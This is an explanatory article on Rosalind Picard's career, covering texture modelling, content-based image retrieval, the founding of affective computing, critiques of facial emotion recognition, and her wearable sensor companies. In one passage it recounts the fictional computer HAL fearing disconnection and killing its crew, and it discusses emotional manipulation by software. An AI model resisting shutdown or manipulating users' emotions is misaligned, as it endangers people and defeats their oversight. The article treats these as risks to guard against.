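# Rosalind Picard's professional life, from Georgia Tech and Bell Labs to the MIT Media Lab

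## Engineering training and mathematical models of images, 1980 to 1997

Rosalind Picard is an American electrical engineer and computer scientist who named and helped found the field of affective computing, the study of computing that relates to, arises from or deliberately influences emotion. Since 1991 she has been on the faculty of the MIT Media Lab, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology laboratory where engineers work with designers, artists and educators on new uses of technology. She also co-founded two companies, Affectiva and Empatica, according to her official MIT Media Lab biography, *Rosalind W. Picard*. In her early years she studied how to describe the look of grass or brick in a few numbers, and how to use those numbers to search a collection of pictures.

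### Georgia Tech, Bell Labs and MIT

Picard studied electrical engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta from 1980 to 1984 and graduated with highest honours. She had summer jobs at Hewlett Packard, IBM and Scientific Atlanta, which made cable-television and satellite equipment. In June 1984 she joined AT&T Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, at its site in Holmdel, New Jersey. She worked there as a Member of the Technical Staff until March 1987.

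Picard earned a master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science from MIT in 1986, while she was employed at Bell Labs. She held the company's "One Year on Campus" fellowship, which let newly hired engineers study for a master's degree while staying on staff.

Her first work at Bell Labs was on the architecture of signal-processing chips, which repeat the same arithmetic on a stream of sound or image data. Engineers have to divide that arithmetic among circuits that run in parallel or pass results from one to the next. She then moved to image compression, which means storing a picture in fewer bits. Compression leads fairly directly to texture, because a program that can generate a convincing lawn from a dozen numbers doesn't need to store every blade of grass. In *Random Field Texture Coding*, Picard later discussed using her thesis model this way in an image coding system.

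### Temperature and texture: the doctoral thesis

In her ScD thesis, *Texture modeling* (1991), Picard studied how a parameter from statistical physics changes the textures that a probability model produces. MIT awards the ScD (Doctor of Science) as an equivalent of the PhD. Alex Pentland, a computer-vision researcher at the Media Lab, supervised the thesis.

A texture, in image analysis, is a repeated or random surface pattern such as grass, brick or cloth. One way to model it is to give every possible image a probability, so that images with the right look come out likely. A Gibbs random field does this with the formula

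P(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Z

Here x is a complete image, with a grey level for every pixel, and E(x) is its energy, a number computed from how neighbouring pixels compare. Images with lower energy are more probable, and the temperature T determines how much more. Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a made-up example of the effect, an image has 2×2 pixels, each black or white, so there are 16 possible images. The energy of an image is the number of side-by-side or stacked pairs whose colours differ.

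| Images | How many | Energy | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All black or all white | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| One odd corner, or two halves | 12 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Checkerboard | 2 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Each probability is for the whole row. At T = 1, Z is 2 + 12·exp(−2) + 2·exp(−4), or about 3.66, so the probability of a uniform image is 2/3.66, or about 0.55. At low temperature, the uniform images have most of the probability. As T grows without limit, all 16 images approach equal probability, and the chance of a uniform one falls toward 2/16.

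For a real texture nobody can add up Z, since even a 64×64 black-and-white image has 2^4096 possible patterns. Programs get round this by starting from noise and making small random changes, accepting those that lower the energy more readily than those that raise it. When the temperature is high the picture stays close to noise. When it is low, the picture settles. Picard, Elfadel and Pentland (1991), in *Markov/Gibbs Texture Modeling*, reported evidence for a transition temperature between these two regimes: above it all the patterns that the model generates look alike, and below it a pattern evolves down to its ground state, the arrangement with the least energy. (The 2×2 image is far too small to have such a threshold; its probabilities just slide.)

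Gibbs fields were good at producing natural-looking images from few parameters, but Picard (1992) wrote in *Gibbs Random Fields* that the methods for estimating those parameters from a given image had "a lot of problems". She tracked the model's energy as the temperature changed and found regions of different behaviour that resembled the phases of a physical substance. She proposed that these regions explained some of the odd results that estimation programs gave.

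The other main idea in this work was the aura measure. The black-to-white aura measure is the number of white neighbours each black pixel has, summed over all black pixels. In a 2×2 checkerboard, each of the two black pixels has two white neighbours, so the measure is 4. If the top row is black and the bottom row white, each black pixel has one white neighbour and the measure is 2. In an all-black image it is 0. These values equal the energies in the table, so in this small case the energy is the black-to-white aura measure. Picard and colleagues showed that the energy of a much wider class of Gibbs fields, with many grey levels and different weights for different directions, is also a weighted sum of aura measures.

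That result joined two tools that people had treated as separate. The co-occurrence matrix, which dates from the early 1970s according to the survey *Image Retrieval* (Rui, Huang and Chang, 1999), records how often one grey level appears at a fixed distance and direction from another, such as how often white lies directly below black. In the image with the black top row, white lies below black twice, and never above, left or right of it. The counts for the four directions add up to 2, which is again the aura measure. Elfadel and Picard (1994), in *Gibbs Random Fields, Cooccurrences, and Texture Modeling*, made the link explicit for a large class of fields, showing that a table of counts engineers had used as a handy descriptor held the same information as the energy of a probability model.

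The counts could also be used to identify textures a model can't produce. Suppose similar neighbours lower the energy, and the overall share of each grey level is fixed so that the image can't turn uniform. In *On the Structure of Aura and Co-occurrence Matrices*, Picard and Elfadel (1992) proved that for one common model of this kind, under certain conditions on the image and neighbourhood sizes, the aura matrix at minimum energy has non-zero entries only on its main diagonal and the two diagonals beside it. A pixel of grey level 5, for example, can touch only pixels of levels 4, 5 and 6, so the model can't produce a texture with very dark and very light pixels side by side at minimum energy. If contrasting neighbours lower the energy instead, the pattern of zeros flips to the opposite diagonal.

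Structured patterns were the bigger weakness. In *Structured Patterns from Random Fields*, Picard (1992) acknowledged that random fields reproduced irregular surfaces well but regular ones less well. The toy image shows part of the difficulty. A single black corner and a black top row both have energy 2, so they are equally probable, although only the row creates a straight edge across the picture. Separate weights for horizontal and vertical neighbours would distinguish them. But the regularity of a brick wall extends over many pixels, and a model built from small neighbourhoods cannot express it directly. Picard examined two remedies, both of which added outside constraints to the interactions between pixels. Her later work on image search dealt with regularity more directly by modelling it separately.

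### Searching pictures by their content

Picard joined the Media Lab faculty in July 1991. Nicholas Negroponte, an architect and the lab's founding director, compared the lab to the Salon des Refusés, the exhibition of art that the official authorities had rejected, and was proud of supporting research that others might laugh at. Picard didn't stand out as a misfit. In *Affective Computing*, a 2010 memoir that shares its main title with her 1997 book, she recalled that her colleagues saw her as "the electrical engineer" and that she raised more than a million dollars for her group before she turned to emotion.

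The group worked on finding pictures in large collections. Usually, people typed labels for every image and then searched the labels. According to Rui and colleagues, this became impractical as collections grew because the labelling took enormous labour and different people see different things in the same picture. Content-based retrieval compares what the pictures look like instead of using labels.

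In *Photobook*, Pentland, Picard and Sclaroff (1994) described a set of tools for doing this and showed them on images of people, video frames, hand tools, fish, texture swatches and three-dimensional medical data. Photobook fitted a model to each image in advance, stored the model's parameters, and compared those instead of the images themselves. In one collection of 7,561 frontal photographs of faces, each face was represented by 20 numbers, according to MIT Media Lab's *Photobook*, a web page by Picard's student Thomas Minka. A user picked a picture, the program sorted the whole collection by similarity to it, and the user picked again from the new screen. Pentland, Picard and colleagues reported in *Video And Image Semantics* that a typical cycle took less than a second. They found the results on video frames surprisingly good, but some of the computer's similarity judgements hard to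 understand.

Photobook used different models for objects and for surfaces, because exact geometry matters for a face or a tool but not for a surface. For surfaces, the group used a theorem by the statistician Herman Wold that splits a random pattern into components. Picard and Liu (1994), in *A new Wold ordering for image similarity*, used it to separate a texture into parts that correspond roughly to periodicity, directionality and randomness. This directly addressed the trouble with structured patterns, because the regular part of a texture now had its own description and random-field models had to handle only the rest.

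Liu, in *Image and Video Modeling and Understanding*, set out how the search worked in its later form:

1. The program compares the image with shifted copies of itself. In a regular texture the match returns at intervals, while in a random one it dies away after small shifts. From this the program computes a probability that the texture is structured.
2. It describes the structured part by the ten strongest peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, rotated and rescaled so that the same weave photographed at another angle or size still matches.
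3. It describes the random part by 15 numbers, from a model that relates each pixel to its neighbours at three scales.
4. It ranks the whole collection twice, once by each description, and averages the two ranks using the probability from the first step.

In an invented example of the last step, an image ranks 4th on structure and 40th on randomness. If the query is 90% likely to be structured, the image's joint rank is 0.9×4 + 0.1×40 = 7.6. If the query is only 10% likely to be structured, the joint rank is 36.4 and the image drops far down the list.

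The test collection held 1,008 images, nine from each page of the Brodatz album, a book of photographed textures that the field used as a standard. Liu reported that the Wold model came first in a comparison of five texture models. That ranking needs some caution because a rival team also ranked its own method first. Manjunath and Ma's *Texture Features for Browsing and Retrieval of Image Data* (1996), published a month after Liu and Picard's main journal paper on the Wold features, reported the best retrieval accuracy on Brodatz textures for their own features, which use Gabor wavelets (small wave patterns at set sizes and orientations).

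A comparison with human judgments is more persuasive. Liu and Picard had 32 people arrange 20 texture samples from most repetitive to most random, and had a program arrange the same samples by the share of each image's energy in its regular components. The two orders agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement), and the people also agreed well among themselves. The experiment used a small set of textures and tested only one dimension of similarity, though earlier perception research had found that dimension to be the most important.

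Liu and Picard applied the same idea to video, using periodicity in time to detect movements such as walking. In one sequence of a man crossing the frame, the program marked his legs, and also his hands because he was adjusting his gloves with a fairly regular motion.

### The "society of models"

By the mid-1990s the group had several good models but lacked a good way to choose among them. Most systems left the choice to the user, who had to ask for, say, 50% texture and 20% colour. Picard, Minka and Szummer pointed out in *Modeling User Subjectivity In Image Libraries* that most users don't know how to pick such settings.

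Minka and Picard (1996), in *Interactive Learning with a "Society of Models"*, described FourEyes, a program that used examples from a user to choose among groupings of image regions produced by several models. Before anyone used it, each model divided the images into groups of similar regions, and the program stored thousands of these groupings. The user then marked some patches as, for instance, "sky" and others as not sky. FourEyes looked for groupings that contained positive examples and no negative ones, and added them one at a time until all the positives were covered. When several groupings fitted, it chose the one with the highest product of the number of positive examples it covered and a weight reflecting its past usefulness. The program kept separate sets of weights for different kinds of task so that experience with buildings didn't worsen its performance on water.

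For the test, three people outlined regions in 25 photographs of natural scenes and assigned them seven labels, such as "building", "grass" and "person", settling disagreements by majority vote. This produced 4,546 labelled patches. The experimenters then simulated a user labelling the patches one by one with the program's help. When the program used no image model and assumed only that nearby patches share a label, the simulated user had to supply 2,924 examples before every patch was labelled correctly, a ratio of 1.6 patches per example. A texture model raised the ratio to 2, and colour raised it to 2.4. When FourEyes repeated the task with the weights it had learned, the ratio rose to 2.9.

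These gains are useful but fairly modest. The last figure comes from repeating an identical problem, so it is an upper limit for those two models, as Minka and Picard said. In that run, three quarters of the examples were used after the error had already fallen to 25%, which suggests the tool was suited to producing a quick first draft of the labels. When they gave the program perfect groupings, performance improved about tenfold, so it was evidently the colour and texture models that limited performance, rather than the learning method. A longer version of the work won a best-paper prize from the journal *Pattern Recognition*.

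Besides her research on image search in these years, Picard and her student Steve Mann, later a well-known researcher in wearable computers, developed a method for relating and combining several pictures of the same scene. They received a US patent on the method in January 1998.

### The claim to the first retrieval system

In her 2010 memoir, Picard wrote that she was busy in these years building "the world's first content-based retrieval system". The MIT Media Lab makes the weaker claim that her models "helped achieve" the first content-based retrieval of digital images. The published record doesn't support Picard's stronger claim.

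The first Photobook paper dates from February 1994. A team at IBM had already presented QBIC, short for "query by image content", at a conference in San Jose that opened on 31 January 1993. Photobook made its debut at the second conference in the same series. In *QBIC project*, Niblack, Barber and colleagues (1993) described searches by colour, texture and shape, much like Photobook's, and they had a prototype running on a test database of more than 1,000 images. Hirata and Kato (1992) had used the phrase "Content based Image Retrieval" even earlier, in the title of *Query by Visual Example*, a paper they gave in Vienna in March 1992.

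Publication dates don't show who had a program running first, and Picard's group may well have had one working before 1994. But she joined the faculty only eight months before the Vienna conference, and Hirata and Kato must have done their work before they presented it. A claim to be first in the world would need a dated demonstration from those eight months or earlier. Picard warned readers of the memoir that she is not a historian.

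Photobook was one of a handful of early systems. In 1996, Minka and Picard listed it beside QBIC and two others and complained that all four offered many ways to organize pictures but little help in choosing one. FourEyes was their response, and it gives the group a better claim to originality than Photobook's date does.

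## The argument for affective computing and the first experiments, 1995 to 2005

Photobook could find more pictures like the one a user had picked, but it could not tell which pictures the user cared about. This limitation was obvious with video. In her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, Picard wrote that teaching a computer to find "more shots like this" was difficult, and that finding the most interesting part was much harder because interest involves attention and emotion. In her 2010 memoir, she recalled an earlier version of the problem: engineers at Bell Labs and MIT had found many clever ways to speed up signal processing, but nobody had worked out how to give a computer priorities that could shift when something new happened.

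### From image models to emotion

According to the memoir, Picard thought the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was responsible for perception until one Christmas, when she read *The Man Who Tasted Shapes* by the neurologist Richard Cytowic. The book is about synesthesia, a condition in which one sense triggers another, so that a person might feel shapes while tasting soup. Cytowic reported that during these episodes activity fell in the cortex and rose in the limbic system, a set of deeper structures involved in attention, memory and emotion.

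Picard also read the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who had shown that a rat can learn to fear a tone even after surgeons remove the part of its cortex that handles sound. The work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio mattered most to her argument. He described patients with frontal-lobe damage who had lost some of their capacity to feel and who took enormous amounts of time over decisions that other people make easily. Cytowic's evidence seems the weakest of the three for her purpose, since synesthesia is unusual and may reveal little about how most people see.

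According to her memoir, the main source for these events, Picard spent the holidays and part of January writing a paper on computers and emotion, which she passed round the lab. A student brought her six books to read. She found that psychologists had more than a hundred definitions of emotion and mostly measured it with questionnaires, which they knew to be unreliable. She revised the paper and sent it to a journal. One reviewer thought the content better suited to an in-flight magazine, and the journal rejected it.

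In July 1995 Picard gave her first talk on affective computing outside MIT, at Ricoh's laboratory in Silicon Valley. Her host, the pattern-recognition researcher Peter Hart, urged her to drop image retrieval and work on emotion full time. In August she told the Media Lab's director that she was renaming her research group "Affective Computing". He liked the name, and said it "is nicely confused with effective". Unrestricted corporate funding to the lab paid for the group's start.

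Picard signed a book contract in 1996, and MIT Press published *Affective Computing* in 1997. She added the new book to her tenure case. All her peer-reviewed journal articles until then were about images, and she heard that some reviewers wondered whether the book and the papers had the same author. MIT gave her tenure in 1998.

Other records support the outline of her account. The report is the Media Lab's Technical Report No. 321, and the book's publication date is on record. The memoir also mentions her chapter in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection about the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which Times Higher Education covered in *A HAL of a way to take the chip off Marvin's cold shoulder*. First Monday's *FM Interviews* gave her title as associate professor just after the book came out, but MIT has associate professors both with and without tenure, so the title doesn't show when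 the tenure decision was made. The rejection is harder to check because she doesn't name the journal. She told a similar story in Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), but her own retelling isn't independent evidence.

Researchers were already studying emotion before Picard's report, although her memoir described it as a topic that serious people avoided, and her colleagues may well have felt that way. The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman (2009) pointed out in *Damasio's Error* that the journal *Cognition and Emotion* had started in 1987 and published a paper of his that year. Picard's report cited programs that recognized several facial expressions, a speech synthesizer with adjustable emotion, and AI models of how emotions arise. She gave these scattered efforts a common name and argued that engineers should treat them as one field.

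### Recognizing, expressing and "having" emotion

In the 1995 report, Picard defined affective computing as "computing that relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". The usual version, which appears in the 1997 book, has "deliberately" before "influences". The adverb is useful because the 1995 wording covers nearly all software, including a word processor that upsets its user by crashing and losing an afternoon's work. Her memoir gives "deliberately" as part of the 1995 definition and also changes "or" to "and", which would exclude almost everything.

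Picard treated perceiving emotion and expressing it as separate abilities, which gives four kinds of computer:

| | Can't express emotion | Can express emotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can't perceive it** | Most computers in 1995 | A Macintosh that shows a smiling disk |
| **Can perceive it** | A teaching program that slows down for a frustrated pupil | The same program with an encouraging voice |

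Picard's case for computers that perceive emotion was practical. Her main example was a computer piano teacher. If the pupil is making mistakes and getting frustrated, the teacher should slow down, and if the pupil is pleased and doing well, it can offer something harder. Without some reading of the pupil's state, it can judge only by the wrong notes. She argued for computers that express emotion because people already respond to computers socially and text loses tone of voice. People who rely on speech synthesizers would also benefit from a voice that could sound pleased or annoyed.

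Damasio's patients are relevant to a different question, whether a computer needs something like emotions of its own. Logic allows endless conclusions from any set of facts, and a reasoner has to ignore most of them. Picard took from Damasio the idea that emotion lets people do this by biasing them toward some options before they have examined the rest. A machine might need a similar mechanism. She left that possibility out of the table because a computer that acts on its own emotions raises problems that a polite piano-teaching program doesn't.

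In the introduction to *Affective Computing*, Picard proposed that computers should recognize and express emotions and in some cases "have" them. In the report, "have" was a descriptive label, so a computer with too much conflicting information might count as "frustrated". She doubted that electronic computers would have feelings, though she was willing to bet that they would one day be better than people at faking them. Del Pin (2020), in *Resenha do livro Affective computing, de Rosalind Picard*, lists the five components the book gives for having emotions: emotional behaviour, fast primary emotions, emotions that arise from thinking, emotional experience, and interaction between mind and body. Emotional experience is the difficult one, and Picard was still expressing "serious doubt" about machines with feelings in 2003.

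### How a computer might infer a feeling

Picard's proposal for recognition came straight from her earlier work on probability models. Nobody can observe an emotional state directly, but a program can observe things that depend on it, such as pitch of voice, and work backwards. Her example was a hidden Markov model with the three states interest, distress and joy. The model contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and the probability of each observation given a state. If the previous state is known, the rule for one step is:

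P(state now | observation) ∝ P(state now | previous state) × P(observation | state now)

In an invented example, a high-pitched voice occurs 80% of the time in joy, 40% in distress and 30% in interest. A pupil who was interested a moment ago has a 40% chance of moving to joy, a 50% chance of staying interested and a 10% chance of becoming distressed. If the pupil's voice is now high, multiplying the two probabilities for each state gives 0.32 for joy, 0.15 for interest and 0.04 for distress. Joy makes up 63% of the total, so it is the best guess. A pupil who was distressed has a 10% chance of moving to joy, a 20% chance of moving to interest and a 70% chance of staying distressed. The products are then 0.08, 0.06 and 0.28, and the same high voice indicates distress with a probability of 67%. In practice the previous state is hidden too, so an algorithm looks for the sequence of states that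 best explains a series of observations.

An obvious objection was that different people's bodies respond differently to the same emotion. Picard answered by comparing the problem to speech recognition, where a computer that recognizes only its owner's speech is still useful. A program that recognizes emotion likewise needs consistent patterns only within one person, in situations it can identify. This makes the problem much easier and explains why her best-known early experiment had a single participant.

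### The dangers she named

A student asked Picard whether affective computing was better left alone. She first replied that the worst result of recognizing and inducing emotion would be malicious manipulation, and that cinema, marketing and politics already manipulated people's emotions. She thought a machine driven by its own emotions was more sinister. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the ship's computer HAL becomes afraid of disconnection and kills most of the crew.

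Her remedy was to make the machine's state visible. If the crew had been able to see that HAL was afraid, she wrote, the plot wouldn't work. She also wanted programs that read their users' emotions to show which emotion they had inferred. The idea came from videophone experiments at Bell Labs, where she and her colleagues found that they liked to see the picture of themselves that the other person was seeing. According to Del Pin, the book also covered the risks of private data leaking, affective computers making bad decisions, and people using emotional data to deceive others. Visible readings would help users catch mistakes, but they offer less protection against a company that collects the readings to sell something, because the company also decides what the screen shows.

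Picard and Jonathan Klein, a former student in her group, returned to the issue of manipulation in a 2002 paper, *Computers that recognise and respond to user emotion*. They defended software that deliberately responds to users' emotions to help them meet their own needs, including social and emotional ones, and discussed the objections to it. The group had already built such a system, and *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* reported that it appeared to ease frustration.

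Klein, Youngme Moon and Picard tested whether a computer program could relieve frustration in 70 people, whom they first frustrated with a computer game. A text program then ignored the players' feelings, let them vent, or responded with sympathy and signs of active listening. Players who got the sympathetic version chose to keep using the frustrating system for significantly longer than the others (p < 0.01). The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the program had relieved some of the frustration. But a manipulative designer would also want annoyed customers to keep using an annoying product, and the length of play doesn't show whether the program relieved the players' frustration or manipulated them.

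### Sloman's criticism

Sloman reviewed the book in *AI Magazine* in 1999. According to Del Pin, he found its definitions of emotion ambiguous, asked how its approach could deal with emotions that have no measurable bodily sign, and saw no reason to play down language when people express so much of what they feel in words. Sloman's other articles strengthen these criticisms.

Sloman objected to inferring from brain damage that intelligence requires emotion. Damasio's patient "Elliot" did well on IQ tests after a brain tumour and an operation, but he had lost certain emotional reactions and could no longer set priorities, and he lost his business sense, his money and his family. Sloman compared the inference to arguing that a car needs a working horn to start, because damage to the battery stops both the horn and the starter. Emotion and good judgement might likewise share some mechanism without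 either depending on the other.

In 1995 Picard inferred from cases of brain damage that "impaired ability to feel yields impaired ability to make decisions" and wrote that emotions are "essential for rational human performance". The cases fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Sloman granted that it might still be true, and that Damasio had offered further theory to support it. Sloman also thought it obvious from experience that people can settle conflicts between motives calmly, using learned preferences or principles. Calling every preference an emotion would make the claim that decisions need emotions trivial.

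In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) also contrasted definitions of emotion based on measurable signs, such as facial expressions, with theories about mechanisms inside an information-processing system that are hard to observe. Someone can admire a man's courage while being jealous of his wealth. Grief can last for months while heart rate rises and falls with physical activity. It is hard to see how a skin sensor could identify either state.

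In her 2003 article *Affective Computing: Challenges*, Picard replied to several criticisms of the field. According to Del Pin's summary, she said that most studies were short, but her laboratory had measured one person over several weeks with four kinds of sensor and found different bodily patterns for eight emotions. She argued that computers should adapt to people and serve their needs. In response to concerns about manipulation, she said that people also change each other's moods, for instance by bringing a hot drink to someone who is sad, and that computers could do so ethically or unethically.

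## From wearable sensors to Affectiva and Empatica

Picard's experiment on eight emotions used four sensors, more than most people would put up with at school or work. Her group then built two devices that were more practical: a small camera with software that analysed faces, and a wristband that measured sweat. Both became products of Affectiva, and the wristband later led to Empatica.

### A camera for reading faces

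Rana el Kaliouby came to the Media Lab as a postdoctoral researcher from Cambridge, where her 2005 thesis described software that inferred mental states from video of a face. She and Picard wanted to turn the software into an aid for autistic people, many of whom find facial expressions hard to follow in conversation. MIT Technology Review's *Help for Autism* (2006) featured a prototype with a camera at the neck and a computer on the belt.

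The wearable camera often filmed the floor or a shirt pocket because the wearer wasn't facing the other person. In *Affective Computing and Autism*, El Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen (2006) described an alternative. Alea Teeters, a student in the group, had built Self-Cam, which sits in front of the chest and points at the wearer's own face. Two people wearing Self-Cams can exchange results without filming bystanders.

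Madsen, el Kaliouby and colleagues (2008), in *Technology for Just-in-Time In-Situ Learning of Facial Affect*, used software that worked in four steps:

1. It tracks 24 points on the face.
2. From the way the points move, it identifies 20 small movements of the face and head.
3. It combines these into 11 gestures, such as a nod or a smile.
4. A dynamic Bayesian network, a relative of the hidden Markov model in Picard's 1995 report, gives a probability for each of six mental states: agreeing, concentrating, interested, disagreeing, thinking and confused.

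The network had to follow gestures over time because a single upward head movement could be a glance at the ceiling or the start of a nod. The screen showed each state as a coloured bubble that grew as that state became more probable.

Three autistic boys tried the bubbles in a pilot at the Groden Center, a school and treatment centre in Providence, Rhode Island. Seven boys aged 10 to 17 then tried a later version on a handheld computer. Madsen, el Kaliouby and colleagues (2009) reported in *Lessons from Participatory Design with Adolescents on the Autism Spectrum* that some of them became absorbed in pressing the keys, so the team covered the keyboard. The team also replaced the dots marking the tracked points with a plain box round the face, because the dots hid the expressions the boys were supposed to learn. Two boys invented a game in which one made faces and the other "directed" and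 filmed him.

Madsen and colleagues thought the device seemed to help, but these sessions tested only whether the boys could use it and liked it, not whether they read faces better afterwards. In *User-Centered Design of Technology* (2009), Eckhardt, Madsen and colleagues wrote that an experimental evaluation was still to come. A US National Science Foundation award listed on the grants website Grantome also included plans for a clinical comparison with established methods.

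### The wristband

Sweat glands respond to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. As sweat fills the ducts, the skin conducts electricity better. A sensor can measure this electrodermal activity by passing a tiny current between two electrodes. Conductance is the current divided by the voltage, so if 0.47 volts drives 2.37 microamps through the skin, the conductance is about 5 microsiemens. Researchers had studied the effect for more than a century, but mostly in laboratories, with electrodes on the fingers or palms.

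In *A Wearable Sensor for Unobtrusive, Long-Term Assessment of Electrodermal Activity*, Poh, Swenson and Picard (2010) put the electronics into a terrycloth sweatband, with the electrodes against the underside of the forearm. The band weighed 40 grams and its parts cost about $150, while the commercial system they compared it with cost more than $6,000.

They tested it on 26 people. Some pedalled an exercise bike as fast as they could, some counted down in sevens from a four-digit number while a buzzer sounded at every mistake, and some watched five minutes of the horror film *28 Days Later*. Each person wore the commercial device on their right fingers, the new circuit on their left fingers, and a wristband on each forearm.

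The two devices agreed almost perfectly on the fingers, with median correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. That result validates the electronics, but people wear the band on the forearm. With standard electrodes, the median correlation between forearm and fingers was 0.78 during cycling, 0.72 during the film and only 0.57 during the mental tasks. The correlation was negative in 19% of the comparisons between the two sites. The forearm is therefore a usable but noisier substitute for the fingers, and results from one person may not carry over to another.

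A 19-year-old volunteer then wore the band for a week. His conductance often rose when he was studying or taking an exam, but it also peaked every night between midnight and 3 am, while he was asleep. High conductance therefore does not always indicate stress. It reflects arousal of the body, and identifying the cause requires other information.

### Affectiva

El Kaliouby and Picard founded Affectiva in 2009, with Picard as chairman and chief scientist. Its first products were the Q Sensor, a wristband that measured electrodermal activity, and Affdex, which analysed faces through an ordinary webcam. Researchers at the Media Lab had already considered commercial uses. *iCalm*, by Hedman, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, proposed a related wristband to help people who don't speak communicate their feelings and to gather data on customers' experiences.

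Advertising research became Affectiva's main business. The face software suited this work because viewers needed only a webcam, while every participant in a wristband study needed a wristband. By the company's count, it had tested more than 100,000 advertisements in over 90 countries by 2020. In March 2018 it also launched a system that uses cameras inside cars to monitor drivers for drowsiness and distraction.

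Picard left Affectiva in 2013, at about the time it gave up the Q Sensor, and co-founded another sensor company that year. Her departure therefore coincided with a split between the two technologies, although the timing doesn't show who wanted the split.

Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking systems for cars and a former competitor, bought Affectiva in May 2021 for $73.5 million, mostly in shares. The price was respectable but not exceptional, given that Affectiva had raised at least $53 million from investors. Smart Eye took over Affectiva's automotive work and its advertising research.

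### Can software tell what a person feels?

Affdex and similar tools use the Facial Action Coding System, which divides expressions into 46 "action units", each produced by particular facial muscles. According to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, the software detects which units are active and translates the combination into an emotion. For instance, raised inner brows, lowered brows and lip corners pulled down typically count as sadness. Inferring a feeling from these movements is much more contentious than measuring them.

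Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, is the best-known critic of that second step. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues challenged the belief that certain facial movements reliably reveal certain emotions. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, found that typical experiments don't capture how differently people convey emotions in real life. In remarks reprinted in the association's *Members in the Media*, Barrett said people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they aren't.

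Suppose, for example, that someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the rest, perhaps from concentration or bright sunlight. That makes 30 angry scowls and 90 others. A program that labels every scowl as anger would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments, and three quarters of its reports of anger would be wrong.

Barrett's group also studied 604 photographs of well-known actors portraying emotional scenarios. Three experts coded the facial movements, and the actors portrayed the same emotion with different movements, according to Northeastern Global News' *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*. Barrett has not changed her mind as the software has improved, and in November 2026 she explained why machine learning hasn't settled the scientific dispute over how to classify emotions. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your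 face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) described a Canon subsidiary in Beijing that set its office doors to open when someone grinned. The system could detect a grin, but employees can grin without being amused.

Faces carry some information about feelings. *More than just smiling* compared 22 positive emotions and found cheek raising 28% more likely in amusement than across the whole set. If all 22 were equally common, seeing raised cheeks would raise the probability of amusement only from 4.5% to 5.8%. Broader contrasts are easier to detect, and the same paper cites earlier evidence that frowning is 200% more likely when people pose anger than when they pose other basic emotions. However, software may perform better on posed faces than on natural ones. In *Novel Wearable Apparatus for Quantifying and Reliably Measuring Social-Emotional Expression Recognition*, Teeters, Kaliouby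 and colleagues found that Self-Cam videos of real conversations were much more complex than acted ones, with hands over faces and lips moving in speech.

Picard and el Kaliouby had conceded much of Barrett's point in advance. In their 2006 paper with the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, they wrote that no "code-book" links outward signs to inner states, that people express the same state in different ways, and that they sometimes show feelings they don't have. They responded by working with probabilities and combining the face with other evidence, such as posture. They also pointed out that people often misread faces. A panel of 18 people who watched videos of faces labelled six categories of mental state correctly only 54% of the time.

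This is a good reply to anyone who expects certainty from a machine, but a weaker defence of a product that scores a stranger's webcam video with little information about the context. Advertisers can tolerate many errors because they average results over large audiences, as long as the errors don't all run in the same direction. Averaging doesn't protect a person whose employer misreads their scowl.

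### The European rules

European legislators also treated the workplace differently. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. Emotion recognition elsewhere is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people concerned. The preamble cites doubts about its reliability that closely resemble Barrett's.

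The Act doesn't count fatigue or pain as emotions, and detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system infers a feeling from it. A carmaker can therefore install a camera that detects when a driver is drowsy. An advertiser can study the reactions of viewers who know they are being studied, but an employer can't use the same software to check whether staff are happy.

### From an odd reading to a seizure alarm

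Picard discovered the wristband's medical use by accident. In her account, an undergraduate borrowed two of them over a winter break for his autistic brother, and one recorded a spike so large that she suspected a fault. She learned that the boy had had a grand mal seizure, in which the whole body stiffens and jerks. The connection is plausible because a seizure can activate brain structures, such as the amygdala, that are involved in emotion and also help drive sweating.

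In a follow-up pilot study, Goyal, Madsen and Picard (2010) recorded electrodermal activity continuously in patients with epilepsy. In a 2012 paper in *Neurology*, Poh, Picard and colleagues reported that larger surges in skin conductance were associated with longer suppression of the brain's electrical activity after a seizure. Other researchers had proposed such suppression as a possible warning sign of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP), so the wristband might be useful for more than counting seizures.

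Picard co-founded Physiio in 2013. In 2014 it merged with Empatica, an Italian sensor company, to form Empatica Inc., so some sources date the founding to 2013 and others to 2014. Matteo Lai became chief executive, Simone Tognetti chief technology officer, and Picard chairman and part-time chief scientist. Later that year the company raised money from the public for Embrace, a watch that would alert a caregiver to a convulsive seizure.

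### How well the detectors work

The detector measures both movement and sweat because either signal alone can easily cause false alarms. Brushing teeth shakes the wrist rhythmically, and an exam can make the skin sweat, but a convulsive seizure usually does both. In *Convulsive seizure detection using a wrist-worn electrodermal activity and accelerometry biosensor* (2012), Poh, Picard and colleagues divided the recordings into ten-second pieces and calculated 19 features of sweat and movement for each. They then trained a program on labelled examples to distinguish seizures from everything else.

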